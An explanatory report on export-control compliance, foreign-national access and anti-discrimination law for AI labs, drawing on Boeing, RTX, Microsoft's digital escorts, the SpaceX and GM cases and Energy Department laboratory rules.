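Two incidents at Boeing's engineering center in India show that one round of training may achieve little. In October 2019, Boeing sent five Indian employees data on the new Air Force One, mixed into a larger delivery of technology subject to the EAR. Boeing promised training and revised procedures. Ten months later, an employee forwarded an email containing controlled Air Force One documents to two employees at the same center.

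Visitor rules also failed at a Boeing subsidiary in Washington state, where five pilots from the Lebanese armed forces took a drone course and learned about a data link that the licence excluded. The program manager had emailed the registrar about what the course could not cover, but the registrar "failed to notice" the message. At another subsidiary, a trade compliance specialist fabricated five export licences.

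RTX, which owns the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, had an incident much closer to a lab's situation. The State Department's charging document, quoted by Asia Times, describes the release of technical data on the E-3 and a military transport plane to at least one Chinese employee at Collins's site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa.

The cause was misclassification by Collins staff, who misapplied the ITAR's definition of items "specially designed" for military use, according to a summary on the legal site JD Supra. If a company wrongly decides that a drawing is civilian, it will store the drawing in the civilian repository and give it to the civilian team, even if its badge readers and access lists work as intended.

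The same kind of mistake had larger effects at Collins, another part of the company. Collins sent controlled data to firms in China so they could make about 45 types of circuit board. The boards ended up in aircraft including the B-52 bomber and the presidential plane. RTX's *Form 8-K* (2024) attributes most of the violations to past classification errors at companies RTX had acquired or merged with.

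Some RTX employees also took work laptops on personal trips to Lebanon, Russia and Iran. The laptop taken to Lebanon held data on three types of missile, and the government found that this export had harmed national security, according to Breaking Defense (2024). Separating staff by nationality would not have prevented this export, since a native-born citizen with full access could have taken the same laptop abroad.

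Neither the Boeing letter nor the JD Supra summary describes any of the foreign employees as passing files to a foreign government. Both cases include only the unauthorized transfers that the companies found and reported, so the true number could be higher.

The remedies focused on the companies' controls. RTX had to appoint an outside compliance officer with no recent ties to the company, submit to an external audit and review the classification of everything its ITAR businesses make. It also had to build an automated system whose functions included identifying all technical data it proposed to disclose to foreign persons. RTX's agreement does not limit how many foreign nationals the company may employ. Malay Mail (2024) reported that Boeing's terms included an outside compliance officer for at least two years and at least two external audits.

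### Microsoft's digital escorts

Boeing and RTX mostly lost control of documents and parts. Microsoft's case concerns people who maintain live software, which is closer to an AI researcher's daily work.

In July 2025 ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, revealed that Microsoft engineers in China were helping to maintain the Defense Department's cloud systems. The systems held some of the government's most sensitive unclassified data, including material that directly supports military operations. The department's rules allowed only citizens, US nationals and permanent residents to handle it. Microsoft's workaround was the "digital escort", an American with a security clearance who carried out a foreign engineer's instructions. A repair went like this:

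1. A Microsoft cloud product needed technical support, and an engineer in China filed an online ticket to take on the work.
2. An escort in the United States picked up the ticket.
3. The two met on Microsoft Teams, where the engineer briefly described the job, such as updating a firewall or installing a bug fix.
4. The engineer sent the escort the necessary commands.
5. The escort pasted them into the federal system.

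The engineer never logged in to the Pentagon's system, but wrote the commands that went into it.

Microsoft developed the escort arrangement about a decade earlier, when it was trying to win federal cloud business. Indy Crowley, the manager who presented it to the government, told ProPublica that Pentagon officials had raised the possibility of hiring US citizens to maintain the cloud directly. He said this was not viable for Microsoft because the labor costs would have made the cloud too expensive for the government. A former employee who worked on cybersecurity strategy recalled opposing the escort plan as too risky and being overruled. Crowley said he did not remember the discussion.

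Crowley also argued that the extra risk was small. He had once asked a federal official whether only US citizens had worked on the code in products from other vendors, such as IBM, and the official could not say. His argument is fair for software in general but weaker for maintenance. A vendor ships the same program to many customers, who can test it before installing it and may find flaws later. A command that an escort pastes into one customer's live system gets much less scrutiny.

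#### Why the escorts could not judge the commands

The escorts' main qualification was their clearance. In January 2025 Insight Global, a Microsoft contractor, advertised an escort job starting at $18 an hour. The job required a Secret clearance, while specific technical skills were "highly preferred". Many of the escorts were former military personnel, some with little coding experience. An Insight Global escort told ProPublica that the company's team of about 50 handled hundreds of interactions a month with Microsoft's staff in China.

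Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who helped develop the system, said that if an engineer ran a script called "fix_servers.sh" that actually did something malicious, the escort would not know. The Insight Global escort thought someone would eventually catch such an attack, but could not say whether this would happen before it did damage.

More training would have helped only a little because the tasks varied so widely. The underlying problem was economic, since someone who could reliably check a cloud engineer's commands could probably do much of the engineer's job, and would not do it for $18 an hour. Hiring escorts that skilled would have eliminated most of the savings that led Microsoft to use escorts.

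The National Institute of Standards and Technology had already recommended that maintenance workers who are not citizens or lack clearances be escorted by people who are both cleared and "technically qualified." A qualified escort standing next to a technician in a government server room can see what the technician is doing and object. Microsoft also required its escorts to have clearances, but its requirements for technical qualifications were much weaker.

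#### Microsoft's defense

Microsoft told ProPublica that its global staff had no direct access to customer data or systems, and that escorts received training in protecting data and the specific commands they used. Its other safeguards included automated code reviews and a process called Lockbox, in which a Microsoft employee in the United States reviewed requests. Pradeep Nair, a former vice president who helped develop the system, said that audit logs could alert Microsoft or the government to problems and that the remaining risk was minimal. A Microsoft spokesperson told Fox News that everyone with privileged access had to pass federally approved background checks.

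Some of this is persuasive. Logs and a witness make an attack riskier for the attacker and easier to investigate, and Erickson argued that a malicious engineer could have disrupted only a limited range of systems. ProPublica found no attack carried out through an escort session, though it noted that this would be hard to know. But most of these safeguards work after an attack has happened, and the background checks on escorts did not help them read code. Microsoft declined to explain how Lockbox worked, so outsiders can't judge how much protection it added.

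Microsoft said it had told the government about the practice, but ProPublica later obtained a security plan the company had submitted to the Defense Department that did not mention foreign engineers or its operations in China. John Sherman, the department's chief information officer under President Biden, said he had not known about the practice and probably should have.

The department had received at least one warning. In 2024 Tom Schiller, a former Insight Global contractor, complained to a Defense Department hotline and to members of Congress. The inspector general's office at the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the Pentagon's technology, interviewed him and three other people, then closed the case and referred his information to DISA's management. When ProPublica began asking questions a year later, DISA's spokesman could not find anyone who had heard of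 digital escorts.

#### What the Pentagon and Congress did

Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for Defense Department cloud systems within three days after ProPublica reported on the practice, according to Slashdot's *How Microsoft's 'Little Workaround' Created a Major Threat to America's Defense Department*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that foreign engineers "from any country" should never maintain or access the department's systems, ProPublica reported, and he ordered a review. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Jeanne Shaheen, a Democrat, wrote to Hegseth demanding more information.

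In August 2025 Hegseth sent Microsoft a formal warning and announced an audit and an investigation. The following month the Pentagon barred its technology vendors from using personnel based in China (Nextgov, *Pentagon bans tech vendors from using China-based personnel following a ProPublica investigation*, 2025). Congress put a similar ban, which also covers other adversary countries, into the annual defense policy law that President Trump signed in December 2025.

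The September ban was much narrower than Hegseth's statement because it depended on where people worked and named only China. It did not cover an engineer in Hyderabad or a Chinese citizen at Microsoft's headquarters near Seattle, although the older rule on who could handle the data still applied to both. Microsoft would not tell ProPublica whether it would keep using escorts or whether engineers in other foreign countries would take over the work. It confirmed that it had used a similar arrangement in a cloud service for other government customers, including the Commerce Department, which administers the deemed export rule.

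A ban on work from China makes sense even if nationality is a poor guide to loyalty. Jeremy Daum, who studies Chinese law at Yale, told ProPublica that a Chinese citizen or company would find it difficult to resist a direct request from the security services. That pressure is greatest on people who live in China. Chinese police can't go to the home of an engineer who has moved to the United States, though she may still have family in China.

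### Separation inside an AI lab

The Connecticut company can separate its foreign engineers because it makes two radios. The controlled information for one is in particular drawings on a particular floor, and the foreign engineers can work on the other. A frontier lab's work is much harder to divide because most of its researchers work from one codebase, run experiments on one computer cluster, and study one model or a few closely related versions of it.

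The codebase is the easiest of these to split. A lab could move its most valuable training methods into a restricted repository, and some companies already limit access to code like this for commercial reasons. But someone would have to decide which files belonged there and review those decisions as researchers rewrote the files every day. RTX got such decisions wrong for years even with a government list of controlled items, which a lab would mostly lack. Researchers also find mistakes by reading each other's code, so a foreign researcher who can't open the file causing her experiment to fail will have to ask a colleague to check it.

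Permissions would protect the cluster far more than badges and locked floors, which would achieve little because researchers use the cluster from their laptops and may never visit the building. Hundreds of people may need to run a model, but very few need to copy its weights out of the cluster, so a lab can deny almost everyone permission to copy them. This would separate people by job, and it would protect against dishonest citizens and foreigners alike. It would also address the kind of bulk download that Boeing's library allowed.

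The model is much harder to fit into a control plan because its answers don't exist until someone asks a question, so a lab can't mark them in advance as a contractor marks a drawing. Just Security therefore proposes that labs log employees' questions and the model's answers, and keep certain employees out of tests designed to elicit weapons information. These measures would not be enough if the government controlled the model itself, as it briefly did with Anthropic's. A foreign researcher then could not run the model at all, and one whose job is to improve it might have no uncontrolled work to do instead.

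A lab could also try escorting, with a U.S. person approving each of a foreign colleague's experiments. The lab would have one advantage over Microsoft because the reviewer could be another researcher who understood the code. But the burden would be much greater, because supervision would take time from some of the lab's scarcest employees. Even an expert could miss a few deliberately harmful lines in a large change to training code, particularly after many reviews in one day.

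Separation works best when the work is already isolated from everything else. A lab with a classified contract could give a small team of cleared citizens a finished copy of the model on a government network, with separate rooms and a separate roster, while the rest of the company carried on as before. But if a classified test showed that the model could help with a nuclear weapon design, the cleared staff could not describe the dangerous answer to the foreign researcher who had built the model's safeguards. She would have to fix the fault without being allowed to see it.

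## The SpaceX and General Motors discrimination cases

Discrimination law limits a lab's ability to avoid most of this separation by hiring only people who may lawfully see everything. In 2023 the Justice Department accused SpaceX and General Motors of discriminating against non-citizens while trying to comply with export rules.

### Citizenship status and national origin

Federal law treats citizenship and national origin separately. In 1986, Congress restricted employment discrimination based on citizenship through 8 U.S.C. § 1324b, *Unfair immigration-related employment practices*. The statute covers hiring, recruitment and firing, and applies to employers with four or more employees.

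This provision protects only US citizens and nationals, refugees, asylees (people granted asylum by the United States) and many permanent residents from citizenship discrimination. A researcher on a work visa is not covered, so an employer can reject her for lacking a green card without breaking this rule.

Permanent residents lose the protection if they do not apply for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible, which for most is five years after they get a green card. This could matter to Chinese researchers, because China does not allow dual citizenship and some will hesitate to give up their passports. A researcher who waits too long remains a U.S. person under export law, but an employer could reject her for not being a citizen.

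Employers may discriminate by citizenship when a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it, or when the Attorney General decides it is essential for doing business with a government agency. They may also choose a citizen over a non-citizen when the two are equally qualified, though two AI researchers rarely have equal records.

A different law covers national origin discrimination by employers with at least 15 staff. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces it and reproduces its text in *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964* (2023). Title VII bans discrimination by race, color, religion, sex and national origin, and it protects visa holders too. It does not list citizenship, but a citizenship rule is still illegal if it has the purpose or effect of discriminating by national origin, according to a legal commentary, *New EEOC Issuance on National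 Origin Discrimination* (2025). Title VII also covers pay, promotion and assignments, so it applies to a lab that hires a researcher and then keeps her off the best projects because of her national origin.

Title VII has a national security exception. Under the EEOC's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), an employer may deny a job to someone who does not meet the national security requirements described in section 703(g) of the act. Those requirements must come from a security program under a statute or executive order, so a lab's own judgment that Chinese or Russian applicants are risky does not qualify.

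### SpaceX

The Justice Department began investigating SpaceX in May 2020. The company withheld hiring records until a federal court enforced a subpoena. In August 2023, the department filed its case before one of its own administrative law judges. The *Complaint* alleged that from September 2018 to May 2022 SpaceX discouraged refugees and asylees from applying and refused to consider those who did.

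SpaceX told applicants in at least 14 job advertisements and other announcements that the ITAR allowed it to hire only citizens and permanent residents. Elon Musk, its chief executive, posted in June 2020 that US law required "at least a green card". Both claims were wrong, because refugees and asylees are also U.S. persons and export law does not forbid hiring foreign persons.

Much of the evidence came from SpaceX's own records. Recruiters rejected asylees under a code that read "not authorized to work/ITAR ineligible". They used it for one applicant whose experience the hiring manager had called impressive, and for another with a Georgia Tech degree and more than nine years of relevant engineering work. In another case, the recruiter chose a neutral-sounding code about preferred qualifications, but the hiring manager gave the reason as "not U.S. citizen or green card". SpaceX was recruiting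 for jobs that included cook, barista and dishwasher as well as rocket engineer.

Of the more than 10,000 people SpaceX hired in that period, one had identified himself as an asylee in his application, and none had identified themselves as refugees. SpaceX hired the asylee about four months after it learned of the investigation.

SpaceX denied discriminating. Its *First Amended Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2023), from its suit against the government, states that the company had hired hundreds of non-citizens, including some foreign persons who needed special permission. It also states that every employee had access to controlled technology and that some government contracts strictly limited whom the company could employ. The department had alleged that no contract justified the policy.

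The lawyers also pointed out that only about 1% of applications led to a job, and that many applicants who called themselves refugees or asylees were neither. By their figures, about 170 of the 72,000 applications at SpaceX's launch site in Texas came from self-described refugees or asylees. The same share of the company's 1,084,000 applications would be about 2,500, and a 1% success rate would have produced about 25 hires. Even if three-quarters of these applicants had misdescribed their status, SpaceX would have hired about six refugees or asylees. One site may not represent the whole company, so the recruiters' notes are better evidence than this rough estimate.

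Musk called the case "weaponization of the DOJ for political purposes", according to Insurance Journal's *US Sues SpaceX, Alleges Hiring Discrimination Against Asylum Seekers, Refugees* (2023). He said the company had heard repeatedly that hiring anyone without permanent residency would be illegal. By SpaceX's account, one ITAR violation could bring a civil penalty of $1.2 million or more, and a criminal conviction up to 20 years in prison. The civil penalty for discriminating against one applicant was between $557 and $4,465, though the company could also owe back pay. Because the ITAR penalties are so much larger, a recruiter who is unsure whether an asylee counts as a U.S. person has an obvious reason to reject the applicant.

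#### The constitutional defense

SpaceX's main defense had nothing to do with hiring. It argued in a Texas federal court that the administrative proceeding was unconstitutional for four reasons:

- the Attorney General had appointed the judge, although her power to issue final orders required an appointment by the President with the Senate's consent;
- the law made it too hard for the President to remove her;
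- the case belonged in a federal court;
- SpaceX had a right to a jury.

In November 2023 Judge Rolando Olvera halted the proceeding. He found that SpaceX would probably win on the appointment argument but refused an injunction on its other three arguments, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp v. Bell*. A month earlier, the Justice Department had tried to fix the appointment problem by letting the Attorney General review such judges' decisions, and SpaceX challenged that rule too.

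The case then stalled for more than a year. In February 2025, a month after President Trump took office, the department dropped it "with prejudice", meaning the department cannot bring the same claims again. The *Order Confirming Dismissal* (2025) from OCAHO, the Justice Department tribunal that had the case, gives no reason for the decision. Musk was then a senior adviser to Trump. No judge decided whether SpaceX had discriminated, and the definition of a U.S. person did not change.

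### General Motors

General Motors (GM) made a more ordinary mistake. Every American employer must use Form I-9 to check that a new employee has permission to work. The employee chooses which documents to show from an official list, and many choose ones that do not reveal their immigration status. An export check instead determines whether someone is a U.S. person, so the employer does need to know their status.

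From July 2019 to May 2021, GM combined the two checks and, as a result, demanded particular documents from newly hired non-citizens to prove they could work, although the law let them choose which to show. The Justice Department found that, until at least September 2021, GM also required permanent residents to present an unexpired foreign passport as a condition of employment. GM did not need the passport, because green card holders are already U.S. persons. The requirement would have been especially hard on someone who had fled a country and could not safely ask its embassy for a new passport.

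GM settled in April 2023. It paid $365,000, agreed to separate the checks and stopped asking permanent residents for foreign passports. The department published guidance for other employers the same day and later revised it as the Justice Department's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024). It advises employers to:

- check export status only for jobs that involve controlled items, and tell those workers why they are asking;
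- keep the export check and its documents apart from Form I-9;
- write nothing about export status on the form;
- avoid stating in advertisements that export rules require a particular citizenship.

The law firm Pillsbury warned that these expectations could make it harder for companies to comply with export controls. Keeping a second form in a separate folder adds little work, but an AI lab may find it harder to decide whom to check. If only a few of its researchers handle controlled technology, the lab has little reason to ask all of them about their status, whereas if export controls cover the model itself, almost everyone at the lab works with a controlled item.

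### Four policies a lab might adopt

The table applies these rules to four policies. "Government requirement" means a binding law, regulation, executive order or contract term.

| Policy | Without a government requirement | With one |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens only | Unlawful | Lawful for the jobs the requirement covers |
| U.S. persons only | Probably lawful under § 1324b, but open to challenge under other laws | Limits on access are lawful; a hiring ban is less certain |
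| No nationals of named countries | Probably unlawful | Lawful only as far as the requirement goes |
| Vetting by role | Lawful if everyone in the role gets the same checks | Lawful, and may include a citizenship test if the requirement does |

A citizens-only lab would go further than SpaceX allegedly did, because it would turn away permanent residents as well as refugees and asylees. If a classified contract requires clearances for 20 jobs, the lab can reserve those 20 for citizens but must keep its other jobs open to all three groups. It cannot restrict those other jobs on the grounds that everyone might need a clearance one day.

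Hiring only U.S. persons mainly excludes people on work visas, whom § 1324b does not protect from citizenship discrimination. *Anti-Discrimination Concerns in Light of U.S. Export Control Compliance Requirements*, published on JD Supra, reports that the Justice Department still disapproved of such policies. Another JD Supra commentary said the department expected employers to allow reasonable time to get an export licence for a foreign applicant. The citizenship provision does not clearly impose that duty. A rejected applicant would have a better chance under Title VII if the policy mostly excluded people from India and China. She might also sue under 42 U.S.C. § 1981, a Reconstruction-era law on equal rights to make contracts, which some federal courts have let non-citizens invoke against private employers. State law could also limit such policies.

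The riskiest policy is a ban on particular nationalities. If a lab accepts Canadians but rejects Chinese citizens on the same work visas, it cannot say that it rejected the Chinese applicants for lacking US citizenship, since the Canadians lack it too. Even if the lab argued that it was going by citizenship and not ancestry, a court would probably treat Chinese citizenship as a stand-in for Chinese ancestry, because nearly everyone with a Chinese passport is of Chinese origin.

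Export rules distinguish between countries, and employers may follow them, but the rules restrict access to information, not hiring. The June 2026 licence requirement obliged Anthropic to keep foreign persons away from two of its models, but not to dismiss them. It did not affect permanent residents, refugees or asylees. A lab that excluded them as a precaution would have repeated the mistake the department attributed to SpaceX.

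A lab might still refuse to hire a foreign person for a job that consisted entirely of work on a controlled model. It would have a good defence to a discrimination claim if it could show that a licence was unavailable. Its defence would be much weaker if an official had only urged it in private to be careful about Chinese staff, because informal advice is not a legal requirement.

Vetting by role is the safest choice. A lab can, in principle, lawfully check the finances, conduct and foreign contacts of everyone who can copy model weights, wherever they were born, though California's background-report law regulates how employers carry out some of these checks. The lab would face legal trouble if its interviewers asked only Chinese-born staff about their parents, or if it rejected everyone with a relative in China. Asking everyone the same questions will still affect immigrants more, so the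 lab should be able to explain why the role requires them.

### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the Justice Department relaunched its Protecting U.S. Workers Initiative, which uses § 1324b against employers that prefer visa holders to Americans. In the first settlement, Epik Solutions, a technology recruiter in California, paid $71,916. Later settlements were larger, and one involved a frontier lab.

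In August 2026, OpenAI and its subsidiary Statsig agreed to pay $3.2 million to settle allegations, described in the Justice Department's *Civil Rights Division Secures Settlement with OpenAI for Discriminating Against U.S. Workers*, about how they recruited for jobs connected with green card sponsorship. Both companies denied the allegations. Employers usually have to recruit in good faith and fail to find a qualified U.S. worker before they can sponsor someone, according to HR Dive. Engadget's *DOJ extracts $3.2 million from OpenAI over hiring discrimination allegations* reports that $2 million was for back pay and that OpenAI had to advertise jobs on its public website and accept electronic applications. Those terms suggest that investigators thought the sponsored jobs had been hard for Americans to find or apply for. In October, Instacart settled a discrimination case for $5 million,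 Charles (2026) reported in *Grocery Delivery Company Caught Discriminating Against American Workers* on the conservative site Townhall.

The EEOC shifted in the same direction. It issued guidance on bias against American workers in November 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *EEOC Warns Employers of Anti-American Bias in New Guidance* (2025). The National Law Review noted that the agency also revised its web page on national origin, removing a reminder to employers that the law bans discrimination based on citizenship or immigration status.

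The change is in emphasis. The Justice Department's *Civil Rights Division Oversees a Record $18.25 Million Back-Pay Distribution* concerns a similar case against Apple, which the department opened in 2019 and settled in 2023, the year it sued SpaceX. Non-citizens can also benefit from the newer cases. The Justice Department's *Civil Rights Division Obtains Settlement with Company that Discouraged U.S. Workers* covers advertisements by Compunnel, a staffing company, some of which excluded permanent residents as well as citizens.

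A lab that turned away refugees in 2026 would therefore still be breaking the law, but the government would be less likely to sue. A rejected refugee could file a charge within 180 days. If he alleged deliberate discrimination and the department did not bring a case within 120 days, he could take the charge to an administrative judge himself.

The new priorities also affect a lab's easiest way around the export rules, which is to help its foreign researchers get green cards. The OpenAI case makes sponsorship riskier when the lab must show that no qualified American is available. Some leading researchers qualify for green card categories without this test.

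### Suspicion by origin and coercion by governments

A nationality rule treats someone as a risk because of what other people from the same country have done or might do. The person's own conduct cannot change the result. The suspicion also spreads to people the rule does not cover, since a manager who has learned to worry about Chinese nationals may not check which of his Chinese-born colleagues are American citizens.

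Federal investigators made a worse mistake in 2015, when they arrested Xi Xiaoxing, a physicist at Temple University and a naturalized citizen, and accused him of sharing a design for laboratory equipment with colleagues in China. Prosecutors dropped the case after other physicists explained that the drawings showed a different device. Xi could at least answer a specific charge, but a researcher whose manager quietly leaves her off a project may never learn why. Such suspicion harms research as well as the person.

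Supporters of nationality limits reply that they can defend the limits without accusing anyone of disloyalty. A government can threaten a researcher's parents even if she is loyal to her employer, and Jeremy Daum's point about how hard it is for Chinese citizens to refuse their security services applies especially to her relatives in China. Denying her access to the weights could even protect her, because she would have less to hand over under pressure. The Heritage Foundation's *Trying To Protect Sensitive Technology, SpaceX Gets Sued Instead* called a citizenship requirement at SpaceX a "commonsense security precaution" and noted that the FBI has one.

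Coercion is a serious risk, but citizenship is a poor measure of it. A naturalized American whose parents live in Shanghai may be easier to threaten than a Chinese citizen whose whole family has moved to Vancouver. The risk of coercion is an especially weak justification for SpaceX's alleged policy, which accepted permanent residents, who could be citizens of China, and rejected people who had fled persecution and whom the government had vetted thoroughly, as the Justice Department pointed out. Some refugees have relatives at home whom a government could threaten, but so do many permanent residents.

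If coercion is the concern, a lab should ask about family, travel and foreign contacts. Those questions will still affect mostly immigrants, so some of the unfairness remains. A lab can reduce it by asking everyone in the same role the same questions and letting people respond before it restricts their access. The lab also needs employees to report threats against their families, which they are unlikely to do if they expect to lose their jobs for it.

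## Chinese scientists at the Energy Department's laboratories

A private lab that refuses to hire Chinese citizens will probably break the law unless a government rule requires the refusal. The government can write such a rule for its own sites, and has done so for some of the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories. Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia work on nuclear weapons. Most of the others mainly do unclassified science and run particle accelerators, X-ray sources and supercomputers that researchers worldwide apply to use. Some sites do both classified and unclassified work, as a frontier AI lab with a classified contract would.

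### How a Chinese scientist gets in

The current rules are in the Department of Energy's *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program* (2026), an order dated March 31. It applies to anyone without US citizenship, including permanent residents, and covers remote access as well as visits.

Suppose Berkeley Lab in California wants to hire a Chinese citizen with a new doctorate to train AI models that predict how battery materials behave. The lab first files a request in the department's tracking database, which only US citizens may open. The request lists the technology she will use, the areas she will enter, the program her work supports and the dates. Because the department treats China as a "country of risk", she must also complete a supplemental questionnaire. A French applicant would instead send a CV listing every job since age 18.

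The lab then checks whether her topic is a "sensitive subject". These include export-controlled technology and anything restricted in the department's Science and Technology Risk Matrix, a list of emerging technologies that other rules don't protect. Non-citizens can't start work on such a subject until they have been through a review, according to Berkeley Lab's *Sensitive Subjects*. At a 2025 hearing, a former head of the department's science programs named AI, high-performance computing and battery science among the fields the labs considered extraordinarily high-risk (Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, *Research Security Risks Posed by Foreign Nationals from Countries of Risk*, 2025). The new hire's project involves all three, so part of it may well be restricted.

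The department's Office of Intelligence and Counterintelligence runs "indices checks", asking other agencies whether they hold any information about a foreign researcher. The department recommends allowing 45 days for the checks, and a Chinese national can't start until they are finished. They show only what American agencies already know. The agencies may have nothing on a 27-year-old who has never worked for a government, even if the Chinese government intends to use her.

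Who can approve a Chinese scientist to work at a lab depends on whether her topic is restricted. If it isn't, the lab's director can usually approve her or delegate the decision to another US citizen on the staff. If it is, the head of the Energy Department's local office must first agree to pursue the request. The lab then has to explain how her work would benefit the United States, the counterintelligence office vets her more thoroughly, and an under secretary in Washington or a designee makes the final decision.

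The Chinese applicant's approval lasts at most two years before the lab has to apply again. The French applicant could get four years for work on a subject that isn't sensitive, outside the more secure areas. Both need a host at the lab who understands the work well enough to follow what they are doing. Many of Microsoft's digital escorts would not have met that requirement. The Chinese applicant's host also cannot be a Chinese national.

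Visiting users are a large exception. A Chinese scientist who comes to run an experiment at a civilian laboratory's user facility under a standard user agreement skips the risk-matrix review but still goes through the indices checks. Some of these facilities are supercomputers, so the exception can matter for AI research.

The order also defines nationality broadly. It counts any foreign national born in a country of risk as a national of that country, along with anyone who works for an institution there. A Chinese-born researcher who had become a Canadian citizen would be Canadian under the EAR but Chinese under the order. The order would not apply to her if she had become a U.S. citizen.

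### What the approval permits

This approval lets a person use particular unclassified information and enter particular areas until a stated date. It isn't a clearance, though news reports sometimes call it one, and it doesn't replace an export licence where the technology requires one.

The citizenship rule for security clearances applies to laboratory staff as it does to everyone else. The Department of Energy's *Classified Visits Involving Foreign Nationals* (2004) allowed foreign visitors to see classified information only under an international agreement or treaty, so ordinary approval was not enough.

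The separation complicates supervision. A Chinese national may not directly supervise a contractor employee who has a clearance unless a senior official grants a two-year waiver. Even with the waiver, the supervisor cannot see the classified part of the employee's work. A manager could therefore be responsible for an employee's performance without knowing much of what the employee did.

### The ban at the weapons laboratories

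Citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea face a much stricter rule at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. The defense policy law for fiscal 2025 bars them from these three laboratories, as well as from nuclear weapons factories and sites that support the Navy's reactors. The ban took effect in April 2025. It exempts areas open to the public, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

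The Secretary of Energy, or the head of the department's nuclear security agency, can waive the ban for one person at a time. Whoever grants the waiver must certify in writing to the congressional defense committees that admitting the person is in the national security interest. The scientist must still go through the ordinary checks.

Under the 2026 order, the ban applies to a banned country's citizens, even those with green cards, and to its agents. It does not depend on birthplace. A Chinese citizen with a green card who has lived in New Mexico for 15 years therefore needs a waiver to enter Los Alamos, while a Chinese-born Canadian citizen can apply through the normal process. Export law would favor the green card holder instead, because it counts that person, but not the Canadian, as a U.S. person.

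### How many Chinese nationals have access

Politicians have cited several figures that count different things. The table gives the main ones, from the 2025 hearing, a January 2026 letter published by Senator Tom Cotton's office in *Cotton, Senators to Wright* (2026), and a June letter released by Senator Mike Lee's office (2026).

| Period | Number | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest year available in February 2025 | About 8,000 of 40,000 | Chinese and Russian scientists among all foreign visitors | Senate hearing |
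| Fiscal 2024 | About 3,200 | Chinese nationals approved for access to sites, information or technology, excluding permanent residents | January 2026 letter |
| Fiscal 2025 | About 1,900 | Short-term visits by Chinese nationals | June 2026 letter |
| Fiscal 2025 | About 1,300 | Long-term research assignments | June 2026 letter |
| Fiscal 2025 | About 2,100 | Formal employment | June 2026 letter |
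| Fiscal 2025 | More than 5,000 | Times Chinese nationals used user facilities, in person or remotely | June 2026 letter |

The fiscal 2025 figures can't safely be added together, because one person might visit twice and also use a supercomputer from home. The earlier figure of 8,000 and the 2024 figure of 3,200 don't establish a one-year drop, because the first includes Russians and may count people differently. Visits and assignments in 2025 also total 3,200, which could be a coincidence or could mean that the 2024 figure left out employees.

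None of these counts separates students measuring crystals for a journal article from people working on restricted AI projects, which would be the most useful distinction. In June, Cotton and Lee asked the department how many Chinese nationals could access controlled technology or other sensitive research.

### The 2025 hearing

The Senate Energy Committee held its hearing on February 20, 2025. The three witnesses were Paul Dabbar, who ran the department's science programs in President Trump's first term; Geraldine Richmond, who ran them under President Biden; and Anna Puglisi, formerly the government's national counterintelligence officer for East Asia. Nobody then working at the department or its laboratories testified. Senator Martin Heinrich, the senior Democrat, complained that the committee had always discussed the subject in classified sessions before and that he could not properly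 answer some of the testimony in public.

Dabbar described extensive theft, saying Chinese employees at the laboratories had stolen inventions, taken them to China to commercialize and recruited colleagues to help. He also said his team had found many people working for China, including on "joint nuclear weapons work" at one laboratory. Lee, the chairman, said former laboratory researchers were helping China build hypersonic missiles, submarines and warheads that penetrate deep underground. Their spoken remarks contained few details that an outsider could check, although Dabbar's written submission ran to about 100 pages.

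Some of the problems Dabbar found could be fixed without a nationality rule. When he took office, department policy allowed laboratory researchers to also hold paid jobs with the Chinese state. He banned this, along with membership of Chinese talent programs, which recruit scientists working abroad. The bans apply to Americans too. Richmond told the committee that she had recently received an offer of $40,000 for an hour's work in China.

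Puglisi said that Chinese law can compel citizens to hand over information regardless of who owns it, and that the government punishes its critics. She had faced legal threats over her own research. She agreed with Lee's suggestion that the pressure on Chinese nationals in the laboratories must be immense. But she warned that "closing our eyes or closing our doors" would only benefit China. She proposed clear standards for visiting scientists, with faster approval for those who accepted them.

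Richmond and the Democrats argued that the laboratories needed foreign talent. Heinrich pointed out that Enrico Fermi and Hans Bethe, who helped build the atomic bomb, came from countries the United States was fighting. Richmond said that 81% of Chinese graduates were still in the United States after ten years. She also worried that Congress would restrict research the laboratories intended to publish anyway. Puglisi replied that a published paper leaves out much of the data, the practical know-how and the failed attempts, which are often what people steal. AI papers have the same gaps, since they rarely list every failed training run.

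Senator Bill Cassidy, a Republican, raised a case that is evidence against excluding Chinese scientists. He recalled a Chinese scientist in the 1940s or 1950s who lost his clearance in the United States, went home and helped start China's missile program. Cassidy did not name him, but the description fits Qian Xuesen, a rocket engineer at Caltech.

Cotton argued that access was not reciprocal. He said that one in five foreign scientists at the laboratories was Chinese or Russian, while those countries let no Americans into their equivalents. Senator James Risch added that he had never met anyone who had been inside a Chinese laboratory, and Richmond told him that she had, in 2010. The imbalance is real, but it is weak evidence of whether a particular Chinese physicist helps or harms an American laboratory.

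The practical disagreement was about whether a ban should be the default. Dabbar complained that individual laboratories were making decisions once made in Washington. He wanted to extend the weapons laboratories' ban to all 17 laboratories, with waivers. The Senate Intelligence Committee had approved a similar plan 17 to 0 the year before, but the final defense bill did not include it. Senator Angus King, an independent who votes with the Democrats, asked what discoveries would be lost under a complete ban. Dabbar replied that waivers would keep some flexibility. The amount of flexibility would depend on how many waivers officials were willing to sign, and an official who signed one would be blamed if the scientist turned out to be a thief.

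### The Genesis Mission and the request for a complete ban

The argument became more urgent in November 2025, when President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order. MeriTalk describes it as an AI and supercomputing platform that the Energy Department is to build to speed up research in fields such as biotechnology, quantum science and advanced materials.

The laboratories were already working with frontier labs. According to CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, AI companies are running short of good training data, while the laboratories have decades of scientific records and can generate more data by simulation. In return, the laboratories get the companies' models. Los Alamos, for example, runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer for national security research.

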